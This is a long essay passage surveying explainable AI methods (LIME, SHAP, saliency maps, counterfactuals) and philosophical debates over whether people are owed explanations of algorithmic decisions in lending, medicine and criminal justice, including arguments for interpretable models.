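# The ethical risks of explainable AI and the limits of algorithmic explanations

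## What is explainable AI, and why is it expected to make AI trustworthy?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that give people reasons for what an artificial intelligence (AI) model did. A bank's model may rate a loan applicant as high risk with no explanation. An XAI method supplies one, for instance by listing the facts about the applicant that raised the rating, or by identifying what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. Researchers and companies have adopted these methods largely because they hope people will trust AI systems more readily, and more wisely, if they can see reasons for the results.

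MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a sizeable explanation component, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025). People had written MYCIN's rules, so an explanation could simply repeat one, for example that there is strong evidence an organism is *Neisseria* if it stains gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus. The term explainable AI (XAI) came into general use much later, through a research programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025). Trust has to be appropriate because a user who trusts a faulty model more after reading an explanation is worse off than before.

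### Why models are opaque

Developers choose the general form of a modern machine-learning model but don't write its rules. Instead, a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of past examples. Even a small model is hard to interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student and has 941 weights. Networks that recognise images have millions. Because the effect of each weight depends on the others, an applicant or a student would learn nothing useful from a list of them all.

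An algorithm can be opaque because it is too complex for a layperson to understand or because its owner keeps it confidential. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, takes this distinction from the computer scientist Ed Felten. XAI methods address complexity. If a bank keeps a very simple scoring formula secret, the remedy is to disclose it.

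Developers can avoid complexity by using an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Examples include a short list of rules or a scorecard that adds up points. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use such models wherever the stakes are high, instead of building an opaque model and explaining it afterwards.

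*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) proposed a strict test, under which a model is interpretable only if a person could take the input and the model's weights and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of a thousand features fails this test, as does a very deep decision tree, while a compact neural network may come closer to passing. Single weights can also mislead, since the association between vaccination and flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has data on age and immune deficiency.

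In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but note that there is not yet a known way to build interpretable large language models.

The other response is post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate algorithm to explain a finished model that its builders did not design for human understanding. The developer keeps the opaque model and whatever accuracy it has, but the explanation is an approximation and may not match what the model did.

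Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of a loan, while a global explanation covers the whole model's behaviour, such as how it treats income across all applicants. Local explanations cannot simply be combined into a global one, because a feature that matters little in general may decide a particular case.

### How four kinds of explanation are made

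**Local surrogate models.** Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Its idea is to imitate a complex model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single input. Take a document that a classifier has labelled "atheism". LIME makes thousands of copies, deleting a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. It gives more weight to copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with a cap on the number of words that may appear in the sum. The weights of those words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

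$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the input $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error of the imitation with close copies counting most, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanations gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. LIME approximates a model's behaviour near an input with a weighted sum, which will not fit well if that behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input.

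**Shapley attributions.** LIME's output is a feature attribution, meaning an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based another attribution method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features, and the payoff is the model's prediction. Let $F$ be the set of all features, and let $v(S)$ be the prediction to expect when only the features in the subset $S$ are available. The attribution for feature $i$ is

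$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction in front averages those changes over every order in which the features could be added.

Suppose a bank's model predicts the risk that an applicant will default. With no information about her, the expected risk is 0.2. Her low income alone brings it to 0.3, a missed payment alone brings it to 0.4, and both together bring it to 0.7. Two features can arrive in two orders:

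| Order of arrival | Low income adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| Missed payment first | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average (the attribution) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The attributions sum to 0.5, which equals the rise from 0.2 to 0.7. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, only one additive attribution has local accuracy and two further properties: a missing feature receives zero, and a feature's attribution never falls if the model changes in a way that keeps the feature's contribution the same or increases it.

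The numbers are still hard to interpret, despite the proof. Low income alone adds 0.1 and a missed payment alone adds 0.2, but together they add 0.5. The Shapley rule splits the extra 0.2 equally between them, which brings income to 0.2. An applicant who sees "income: 0.2" cannot tell that low income matters three times as much beside a missed payment as it does alone. The calculation also grows quickly, because thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Software therefore approximates, often by treating the features as independent, which income and payment history probably are not.

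A common explanation for images is a **saliency map**, which shows the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so that the size of the weight is the importance of the pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel. For a given image and class, such as "dog", the method computes all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network and displays their size as brightness. Bright pixels are those that need the least change to affect the score the most. The values measure sensitivity to small changes and, unlike Shapley attributions, do not add up to the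 score. Lipton warns that the map may look very different once a single pixel has moved.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. SHAP does not provide this information. In the earlier loan example, the 0.3 for the missed payment is an average over the orders in which features can be added, so the applicant's risk would not necessarily have fallen by 0.3 had she paid on time.

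To find a counterfactual, an algorithm leaves the model as it is and searches for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ is the distance between the altered input and the real one. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$. The results depend heavily on how it measures distance. When Wachter and colleagues applied a plain distance to their law-school model, the search proposed students with grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, because a one-point change counted the same for grades as for exam scores, which have a much wider range. Scaling each feature by its usual spread removed the absurd grades. For everyday use, they suggest a measure that also favours changing few features.

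In the same experiment, the nearest counterfactuals for Black students included a change of race to white, which is evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one of many ways to reach a different result.

With language models, explanations can also be text. A rationale picks out a subset of the input, such as two sentences of a medical record, as the part that mattered. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text the model writes before its answer.

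### Trust and trustworthiness, plausibility and faithfulness

Much XAI research assumes that explanations increase trust. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) notes that this assumption is called the explainability-trust hypothesis. When Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, 58.8% gave enhancing trust as a goal, while only 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations. The effect appears modest, however. Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and users' trust, or roughly 4% of the variation in trust.

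A stronger correlation would not necessarily be better, because most of the pooled studies measured trust with questionnaires, which record how people feel about a system whether or not it deserves their trust. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the model, and either can exist without the other. A person trusts a model when they believe it will keep to some explicit or implicit contract, such as not discriminating by race, and accept the risk of being wrong. The model is trustworthy if it is capable of keeping to that contract.

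On one account, trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. The proposed test is to make the model worse and see whether users trust it less. If their trust doesn't fall, it came from something else, such as a polished interface. Distrust can also be warranted, when the model's untrustworthiness causes it, and producing such distrust is a proper use of explainable AI.

In an early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom said they trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The students had all taken a machine-learning course, and the flaw was easy to see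 in a highlighted picture. The result therefore shows what explanations can do under good conditions, but it is little evidence that they would help ordinary users find subtler faults.

The explanations in that test worked because they were accurate. Readers usually cannot check this for themselves, so researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

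An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would give a false account of the model. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation of a complex model will ever be produced. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes how to validate faithfulness as an open problem.

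### Who reads an explanation

At least four kinds of people read explanations of the loan model. Its developer wants to find faults and can use long technical output that would baffle the others. An auditor or regulator wants evidence that the model complies with the law and the bank's own standards, which requires rigorous documentation and patterns across many decisions. The loan officer, a professional user, needs to know whether to accept the score for a single application. For the applicant, the person affected by the decision, Wachter and colleagues list three things an explanation could do: help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to succeed next time.

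Martens and colleagues point out that the formality an auditor requires can conflict with the simplicity an end user needs, and that a precise counterfactual for the applicant may reveal an income threshold that the bank regards as proprietary. A purely algorithmic explanation is produced and scored from the model alone, without regard to who reads it or why.

### What an explanation needs in order to support trust

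An explanation must therefore meet four conditions to support warranted trust or distrust. It must be true of the model. Whoever issues it must choose it honestly. Its reader must understand it and use it well. Finally, it must be able to lead to a correction or a remedy when something is wrong.

An explanation must be true to be useful. Martens and colleagues describe a case in which an explanation cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. An applicant who stayed in an unwanted job for two more years because of that explanation would not improve their chances with the model. Even an accurate explanation can be too coarse to help anyone.

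A single decision usually has several true explanations, so whoever explains it can mislead by choosing among them. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have received the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller sum. The bank intentionally withholds another true explanation, that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. Using a misleading explanation to present an unfair model as fair is known as fairwashing. Lipton saw a precedent in human institutions, where admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these terms disguised racial or gender discrimination.

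A faithful and honest explanation can still fail to help its reader. A chart of Shapley values means little to most loan applicants. A doctor may follow a model's bad advice because the explanation beside it agrees with what the doctor already believed. This is an example of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues add that people can gain trust from a model's reasoning only if they already have an idea of what good reasoning about the task looks like. A layperson who can follow every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist medical problem still has no basis for judging it.

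Correction is easiest for developers. In another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, online workers with no background in machine learning read explanations of the newsgroup classifier and marked words that it should ignore. Three rounds took just under eleven minutes per classifier, and the retrained versions did better on the fresh web pages.

A person affected by a decision depends on others for a remedy. She may need recourse, which is a realistic way to obtain a different decision. Advice to earn £15,000 more is not realistic for everyone. Or she may need contestability, which is the ability to challenge the decision and have someone review it. Whatever the law entitles her to, Lipton argues that an explanation helps her contest a decision only if it makes claims she could show to be false and there is some way to change the decision once she has done so. If the bank cites a missed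 payment and she has a statement proving she paid, she needs someone at the bank with the authority to act on it.

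## Are people owed an explanation, or would proven reliability be enough?

XAI researchers often appeal to ethics to justify requiring a bank or a hospital to give explanations, but few develop the argument. Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024), in *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, searched a database of academic papers for work that combined XAI with ethical terms. They found 410 papers and kept 77 after removing duplicates, surveys and papers that did not treat the two subjects together. Of the 77, 29 (about 38%) mentioned ethics only in passing, usually as motivation in the abstract or introduction. Another 21 (27%) named principles such as fairness or accountability without analysing them systematically. Twelve contained real ethical analysis but did not connect it to a particular tool, and nine proposed tools with ethical aims but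 gave little argument for the connection. Only six, or under 8%, built ethical analysis into the design of a method.

All 77 papers mentioned ethics, so the share across XAI research as a whole is probably even smaller. But the search may have missed papers that discuss the same concerns under labels such as "responsible AI", and the sorting depended on the judgement of three doctoral students. Jongepier and Keymolen make a related complaint in *Explanation and agency*. They say that much of the literature covers what explanations are and how to build them, while far less addresses why algorithmic decisions should be explainable or whether anyone has a right to an explanation.

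Some philosophers hold that institutions owe reasons to the people they judge, even when the judgements are accurate. Others hold that well-tested performance matters more, and that machines have no reasons to give.

### Why an institution might owe people reasons

One argument for a right to explanation appeals to autonomy, a person's control over her own life. Taylor (2023) sets it out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* before arguing against such a right. An applicant who learns why a lender refused her a mortgage may be able to change something before she applies again. Someone who learns that an insurer refused to cover her because of an existing illness can't change that, but she can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system.

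This shows that explanations are valuable, but a right to them also imposes a burden on whoever has to provide them. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) tries to justify that burden using an account of rights taken from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also do so better than the alternatives would, without imposing a burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

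The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to pursue them under the rules those decision-makers set. A loan applicant exercises it by planning her finances to meet a lender's criteria or by challenging a mistake, and a citizen exercises it by commenting on a proposed regulation. People need this ability most in institutions that have power over them and are hard to avoid. Vredenburgh's example is IMPACT, a system Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. Its model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

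One objection is that people need only evidence of unfair treatment, which auditors could gather without explaining anything. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known anything was wrong. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful evidence for that purpose. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

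Vredenburgh has two kinds of explanation in mind. One states the rules behind a decision and the main reasons for having them. The other describes what people generally need to do to achieve the result the rules reward, such as repaying a loan. Vredenburgh distinguishes this second kind from a counterfactual explanation of a single model's output. Most XAI methods produce something different from either kind, so even if the argument succeeds, it does not follow that a loan applicant has a right to a chart of Shapley values.

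Knowing the general rules an algorithm follows can be enough to correct individual mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect overpaid welfare benefits. It assumed that a person's yearly income had arrived evenly across the year. People with seasonal or irregular work received false debt notices because the algorithm credited them with income in periods when they had earned little or nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, recipients could correct the errors without a detailed account of how the system handled their cases.

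Simple explanations may be too crude to use, detailed ones may be too hard for most people to follow, and tailoring them to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, along with free access to experts who can interpret it and argue on people's behalf, as caseworkers do in welfare systems. An institution could then keep a complex model and explain it through simpler rules. But when a high-stakes decision distributes harms or entitlements, the right to an explanation would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply. When a decision distributes benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough, provided that it leaves competitors on an equal footing.

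In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, Brand and Nannini (2023) start from the duties of the person who uses the system. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that a moral duty must bind both people in a relationship. If a small business owner demands that a loan officer judge her application on merit, she must accept that the officer could demand the same of her if their roles were reversed. Both must also be able to share and weigh reasons. A model cannot trade places with an applicant, so the duty remains with the loan officer. An officer who approves the model's recommendations without knowing the reasons for them can only answer that "the AI said so", and has become an instrument of the system. On this view, XAI is valuable because it gives the officer reasons to adopt or reject.

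This understates what the officer may know. If the model has predicted defaults well for years, its record is a good reason to believe the next prediction, just as a doctor has good reason to trust a thermometer. But the record does not give the applicant a reason she can examine and answer. She may have evidence that a particular debt is not hers, but she cannot use it against the statement that the model is usually right. The argument from reciprocity is therefore strongest when the person affected by the decision has something to say in reply. It also requires explanations that describe the model accurately, and Brand and Nannini acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether post-hoc methods provide them.

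*From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who makes a decision with the help of an AI system can be responsible for it only if they have an explanation of the system's recommendation.

### Judging a system by its results

The case against a general duty to explain draws heavily on medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London pointed out that doctors already make many well-supported recommendations that nobody can fully explain. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method produces good results matters more than explaining how it produces them. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol). Clinical trials established that it works, and patients have taken it safely for decades, although scientists still do not completely understand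 how it works. A patient who would accept the drug on that basis seems to have no grounds for refusing an equally well-tested diagnostic model.

Building on this comparison, Afroogh and colleagues propose that users' trust should rest on expert verification instead of post-hoc explanations. Qualified experts would check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Each field would need standard tests and a panel of experts with its own criteria. The panel would certify performance under controlled conditions, and records of the system's accuracy in different settings would let other experts challenge the certificate later. The public would benefit through what the paper calls a "reliance-trust chain". Patients, for example, would rely on a system because doctors they already trust had checked it, much as they now rely on prescriptions whose pharmacology they do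 not understand. Developers could still study a model's inner workings to debug it.

Afroogh and colleagues argue against combining the two approaches by having experts check the explanations as well, because an expert who endorses an inaccurate explanation only lends it authority. They also doubt that adding interaction would fix a method whose basic output is a simplified imitation of the model. Their argument is persuasive if post-hoc explanations are usually inaccurate in ways that matter, but it gives no reason to reject an accurate one. The paper offers a good deal of evidence that explanations fail, but its case for verification depends largely on the analogy with medicine and other certified professions.

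Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people want when they ask for an explanation. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that her lack of a long-term loan history made the difference. This may help her next time, but she might reasonably want to know why loan history counts. It could be independent evidence that a person uses credit responsibly, or it could merely correlate with wealth. The second basis is arguably less fair, and she can't tell which one applies just from knowing that loan history made the difference.

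According to Taylor, an automated system has no reasons of this sort, and asking for them is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained. It is also uncertain whether anyone can reliably identify which factors made a difference in a very complex model. Institutions that had to disclose everything such explanations require would face far more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever have. Taylor recommends looking at outcomes. If automated lending consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object, whatever the cause. But Taylor admits that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect an individual's autonomy.

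The comparison with a cloud leaves out the people who built the system. Staff at the bank chose what the model should predict, which data it could use and how much risk to accept, and they had reasons for those choices. Taylor accepts that a model may reflect its owner's reasons but notes that companies usually hide them. Companies can solve that problem by disclosing their reasons, without anyone having to understand the model's weights. A bank could explain why it counts loan history even if it could not trace how the model combined it with a thousand other facts.

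### The double-standard argument

Human decision-makers often do not know what influenced them, and the reasons they give afterwards may be wrong. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics of AI were applying a double standard. People accept a judge's explanation in terms of her beliefs and aims without asking what happened in her brain, and they argued that it would be inconsistent to require more from a machine. Afroogh and colleagues use the same comparison to support certification, since societies license doctors by testing their competence, without understanding how their brains work.

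A higher standard for machines may be justified. Nannini and colleagues, citing work by Kempt and others, note that physicians can take responsibility for their own rules of thumb, whereas an AI system cannot take responsibility for its inscrutable reasoning. An applicant can also object to a loan officer's reasons, and the officer can reconsider, even if those reasons were partly invented. A SHAP chart cannot respond to an objection, so an applicant who receives only the chart loses the chance to have her objection considered.

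A flaw in a model shared by several banks can also affect more people than one bank officer's prejudice, because it can reach everyone who applies to any of those banks, not just that officer's customers.

Vredenburgh accepts the comparison between people and machines but uses it to demand more from both. In Kafka's *The Trial*, a human bureaucracy arrests and executes Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. If his treatment was wrong, then the opacity of human institutions does not excuse opaque algorithms. Consistency requires the same standard for both but does not determine how high that standard should be. Vredenburgh adds that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because explanations of algorithms are easier to produce. They are easier to produce only if simplified explanations are accurate enough to use.

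In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Scott Robbins avoided the comparison by arguing that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what made it. Refusing someone a loan requires a reason whether a person or a model does it, while sorting holiday photographs does not. But Robbins also argued that people can judge whether a model has used acceptable considerations only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they may be able to write the rules themselves and do without machine learning. This overstates the difficulty, because a bank may know that income is a legitimate consideration and race is not, yet still not know how much weight to give income.

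### A clinical case

In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) separates outputs that people can check independently from those they cannot. If a model labels a mole as cancerous, for example, a doctor will order a biopsy, which will show whether the model was right. After that, it makes no difference to the patient that the model responded to a particular pattern at the edge of the mole. Robbins concludes that the explanation has no ethical value here, although it may interest researchers. An unexpected feature that helps a model detect cancer could give them a hypothesis to test.

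The biopsy checks only the moles that the model flags. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 moles, of which 20 are cancerous, and the model flags 60, including 18 of the cancers. Biopsies will show that the other 42 are not cancerous. The two patients whose cancers the model missed may go home without a biopsy, and the ability to check the model's output protects them only if someone actually checks it.

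Even so, better testing would help these patients more than an explanation would. Before the model is approved, researchers could biopsy the moles it calls harmless as well as those it flags, to measure how many cancers it misses. They could also report the results separately for different groups. Robbins notes that the accuracy of such models varies with skin colour, so a good average may hide poor performance for patients with dark skin. A patient in that group needs to know the error rate for people like her, which a highlighted picture of her mole will not show.

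Pinhanez (2021), in *Expose Uncertainty, Instill Distrust, Avoid Explanations*, proposes giving users this kind of information instead of reasons. AI systems should show realistic estimates of their uncertainty, which would have to account for mistakes in the training labels and for conditions that have changed since training. They should also encourage users to doubt the results and avoid explanations that increase users' confidence. Pinhanez supports the last rule by comparing AI with human perception. People usually cannot explain why two objects seem to have the same colour, and a model trained to reproduce such judgements has no better explanation to give. The comparison fits recognising a mole better than assessing a loan. The rule also allows explanations that reduce confidence, like the highlighted snow that led students to distrust the husky classifier.

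Pinhanez still values explanations for the people who develop, audit and certify systems. Afroogh and colleagues describe sepsis models that turned out to be detecting patterns in hospital workflow instead of signs of the disease. They present this as a case of explanations leading doctors to rely too much on the models, but it also shows why a certifier needs to know what a model is using. A model that depends on one hospital's routines may pass every test there and fail at a hospital that works differently. Testing at several hospitals might expose the problem without any explanation, but a certifier who knew about the dependence would know which hospitals to include.

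A model's accuracy also does not determine what the patient should do. If a growth is probably harmless but removing it would leave a visible scar, two well-informed patients may choose differently. They need their doctor to explain the condition and the options. To do this, the doctor must know the relevant medicine and how reliable the model is, but in most cases does not need to know how the model reached its result.

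### A credit case

A mortgage refusal is much harder to test. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and approves 700, and 35 of the borrowers later default. The bank can count those errors, but it cannot observe how many of the 300 people it turned away would have repaid, because they never received a loan. The number might be 100 or 250, and the bank's accounts would look the same. The bank could find out more by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model rejects, but that would cost money and come too late for most applicants.

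Suppose, though, that the bank solved this problem and had a model that predicted every default correctly. Afroogh and colleagues hold that a perfectly accurate system would need no explanation in practice. This is plausible for the mole, because the patient and the doctor both want to know whether it is cancer. In lending, perfect accuracy would show only that the people the bank refused would have defaulted. Some of them might have defaulted because their families were too poor to help them through a difficult month. Knowing who will default does not settle the moral questions of whether a bank may refuse people for that reason and whether the state should then guarantee their loans. Taylor's applicant, who wanted to know why loan history counted, was asking the first question.

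The reliance-trust chain is weaker here as well. A patient can usually assume that her doctor wants her to recover, but an expert whom the bank employs to verify its model will check that it serves the bank's purposes, which may conflict with the applicant's. An independent certifier would be better, but would still have to choose a standard of good performance, such as fewer defaults, more loans to creditworthy people or equal error rates across groups. A model that does well on one standard may do badly on another. Vredenburgh's free expert would work for the applicant and could challenge the choice of standard as well as the result.

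Examining outcomes would catch some injustices that explanations miss. If the bank approves far fewer Black applicants than white applicants with similar finances, that pattern is evidence against the bank even if it gives an acceptable reason for each refusal. But an applicant could not learn from these statistics that the bank refused her over a supposedly missed payment that she could prove she had made, or what to do next.

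How much a person needs to know depends partly on their alternatives. Vredenburgh suggests that a detailed explanation matters less where lenders use a variety of scoring models, because any one set of criteria then has less influence over a person's life. It matters more where people on low incomes depend on credit to pay for education. Sometimes the better reform is to give people more ways to reach the same goal, so that they depend less on understanding the rules of any one.

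Robbins agrees that a loan refusal without an explanation gives a human reviewer too little to go on, but denies that XAI can supply what is missing. A bank would probably not give its model information about race, but the model might learn to use addresses, names or some combination of facts that nobody recognises as a substitute for race. An attribution method would then list factors that look innocent. Robbins compares this to asking an outside panel to guess why a hiring committee chose a candidate, using only the applications and the result. Robbins concludes that post-hoc explanations have no ethical value, and that developers should avoid opaque models wherever people need to know the reasons for a decision.

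That conclusion is too strong, since the counterfactuals for the law-school model did reveal that it depended on race. Explanations may therefore be more useful for showing that a model is bad than for showing that it is good. They could matter a great deal to someone investigating a bank, even if they do little to help the bank reassure its customers.

The bank can meet part of its obligation without any post-hoc method, by stating and defending what it asked the model to predict and what information it allowed the model to use. But to tell a particular applicant which facts led to her refusal, it needs either a model simple enough to follow or a post-hoc explanation accurate enough for her to act on.

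## Can a post-hoc explanation be a true account of what the model did?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation, which is a simpler imitation of the original model, can't be completely accurate. If it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead and wouldn't need an explanation, so it must be wrong somewhere. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue that either the imitation is unfaithful to the original or nobody knows whether it is faithful.

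If an imitation agrees with a bank's model on 90% of applications, 100 of every 1,000 applicants would receive an explanation of a decision that the model did not make. Staff could find those cases by comparing the two outputs. Errors in the other 900 explanations are harder to find, because two models can reach the same output from different facts about the applicant.

Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a linear model that fits the effect of age badly can use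 race to compensate. It could then match most of the scores and still give a defendant a false reason for his score. This objection applies to the explanation and does not show that COMPAS is fair.

An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A viewer learns which part of the picture the network used, but not how the network used it.

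Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that are supposed to stand in for the whole model. Many explanations are much narrower. The counterfactual "The model would have approved you at £45,000" concerns a single altered application, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running that application. It leaves out almost everything about the model, but it may be exactly true. Rudin finds counterfactuals inadequate on other grounds, namely that the smallest change that would help differs from person to person and that officials often have to weigh facts that are not in the database. Explanations that cover more of a model are harder to get right. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to find explanations that people can interpret and that reproduce the model's predictions.

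### Interpretable models and what they cost

An interpretable model avoids the problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, particularly when the data is structured, meaning it comes in tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past offences.

Part of the evidence comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for a short and accurate list of rules. From a family of possible rule lists $\mathcal{F}$, it picks the list $f$ that minimises

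$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f \text{ misclassifies example } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training examples that the list gets wrong, and the second is a penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, the algorithm produced three rules, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list predicts no arrest for everyone else.

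COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but the two models have similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions on these data. The longer form is also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, nearly three-quarters of 130-entry forms will contain an error.

The comparison shows that Florida's courts did not need a secret score with 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner disclosed it. A project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid is more relevant. When Rudin and colleagues ran different algorithms on the same data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. The most accurate models it eventually built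 used only a few meaningful features.

Images and text differ from tabular data, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Large language models still have no interpretable counterpart to compare them with. The case for an interpretable model is therefore much stronger in lending, which uses tabular data, than in reading X-rays.

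Interpretable models also take more work. Someone who knows the field has to decide what counts as interpretable there, and finding the best short model is computationally hard, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. A company may also struggle to sell a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests prohibiting opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. These reports would at least provide evidence from many more applications about how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using interpretable models.

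### Explanations as idealisations

If an institution uses an opaque model anyway, a simplified account of it may still be worth having. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher defended such accounts by comparing them with scientific models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. Real molecules aren't like this, and physicists have a more accurate equation that accounts for their interactions, but a student who learns the ideal gas law understands something new about how gases behave.

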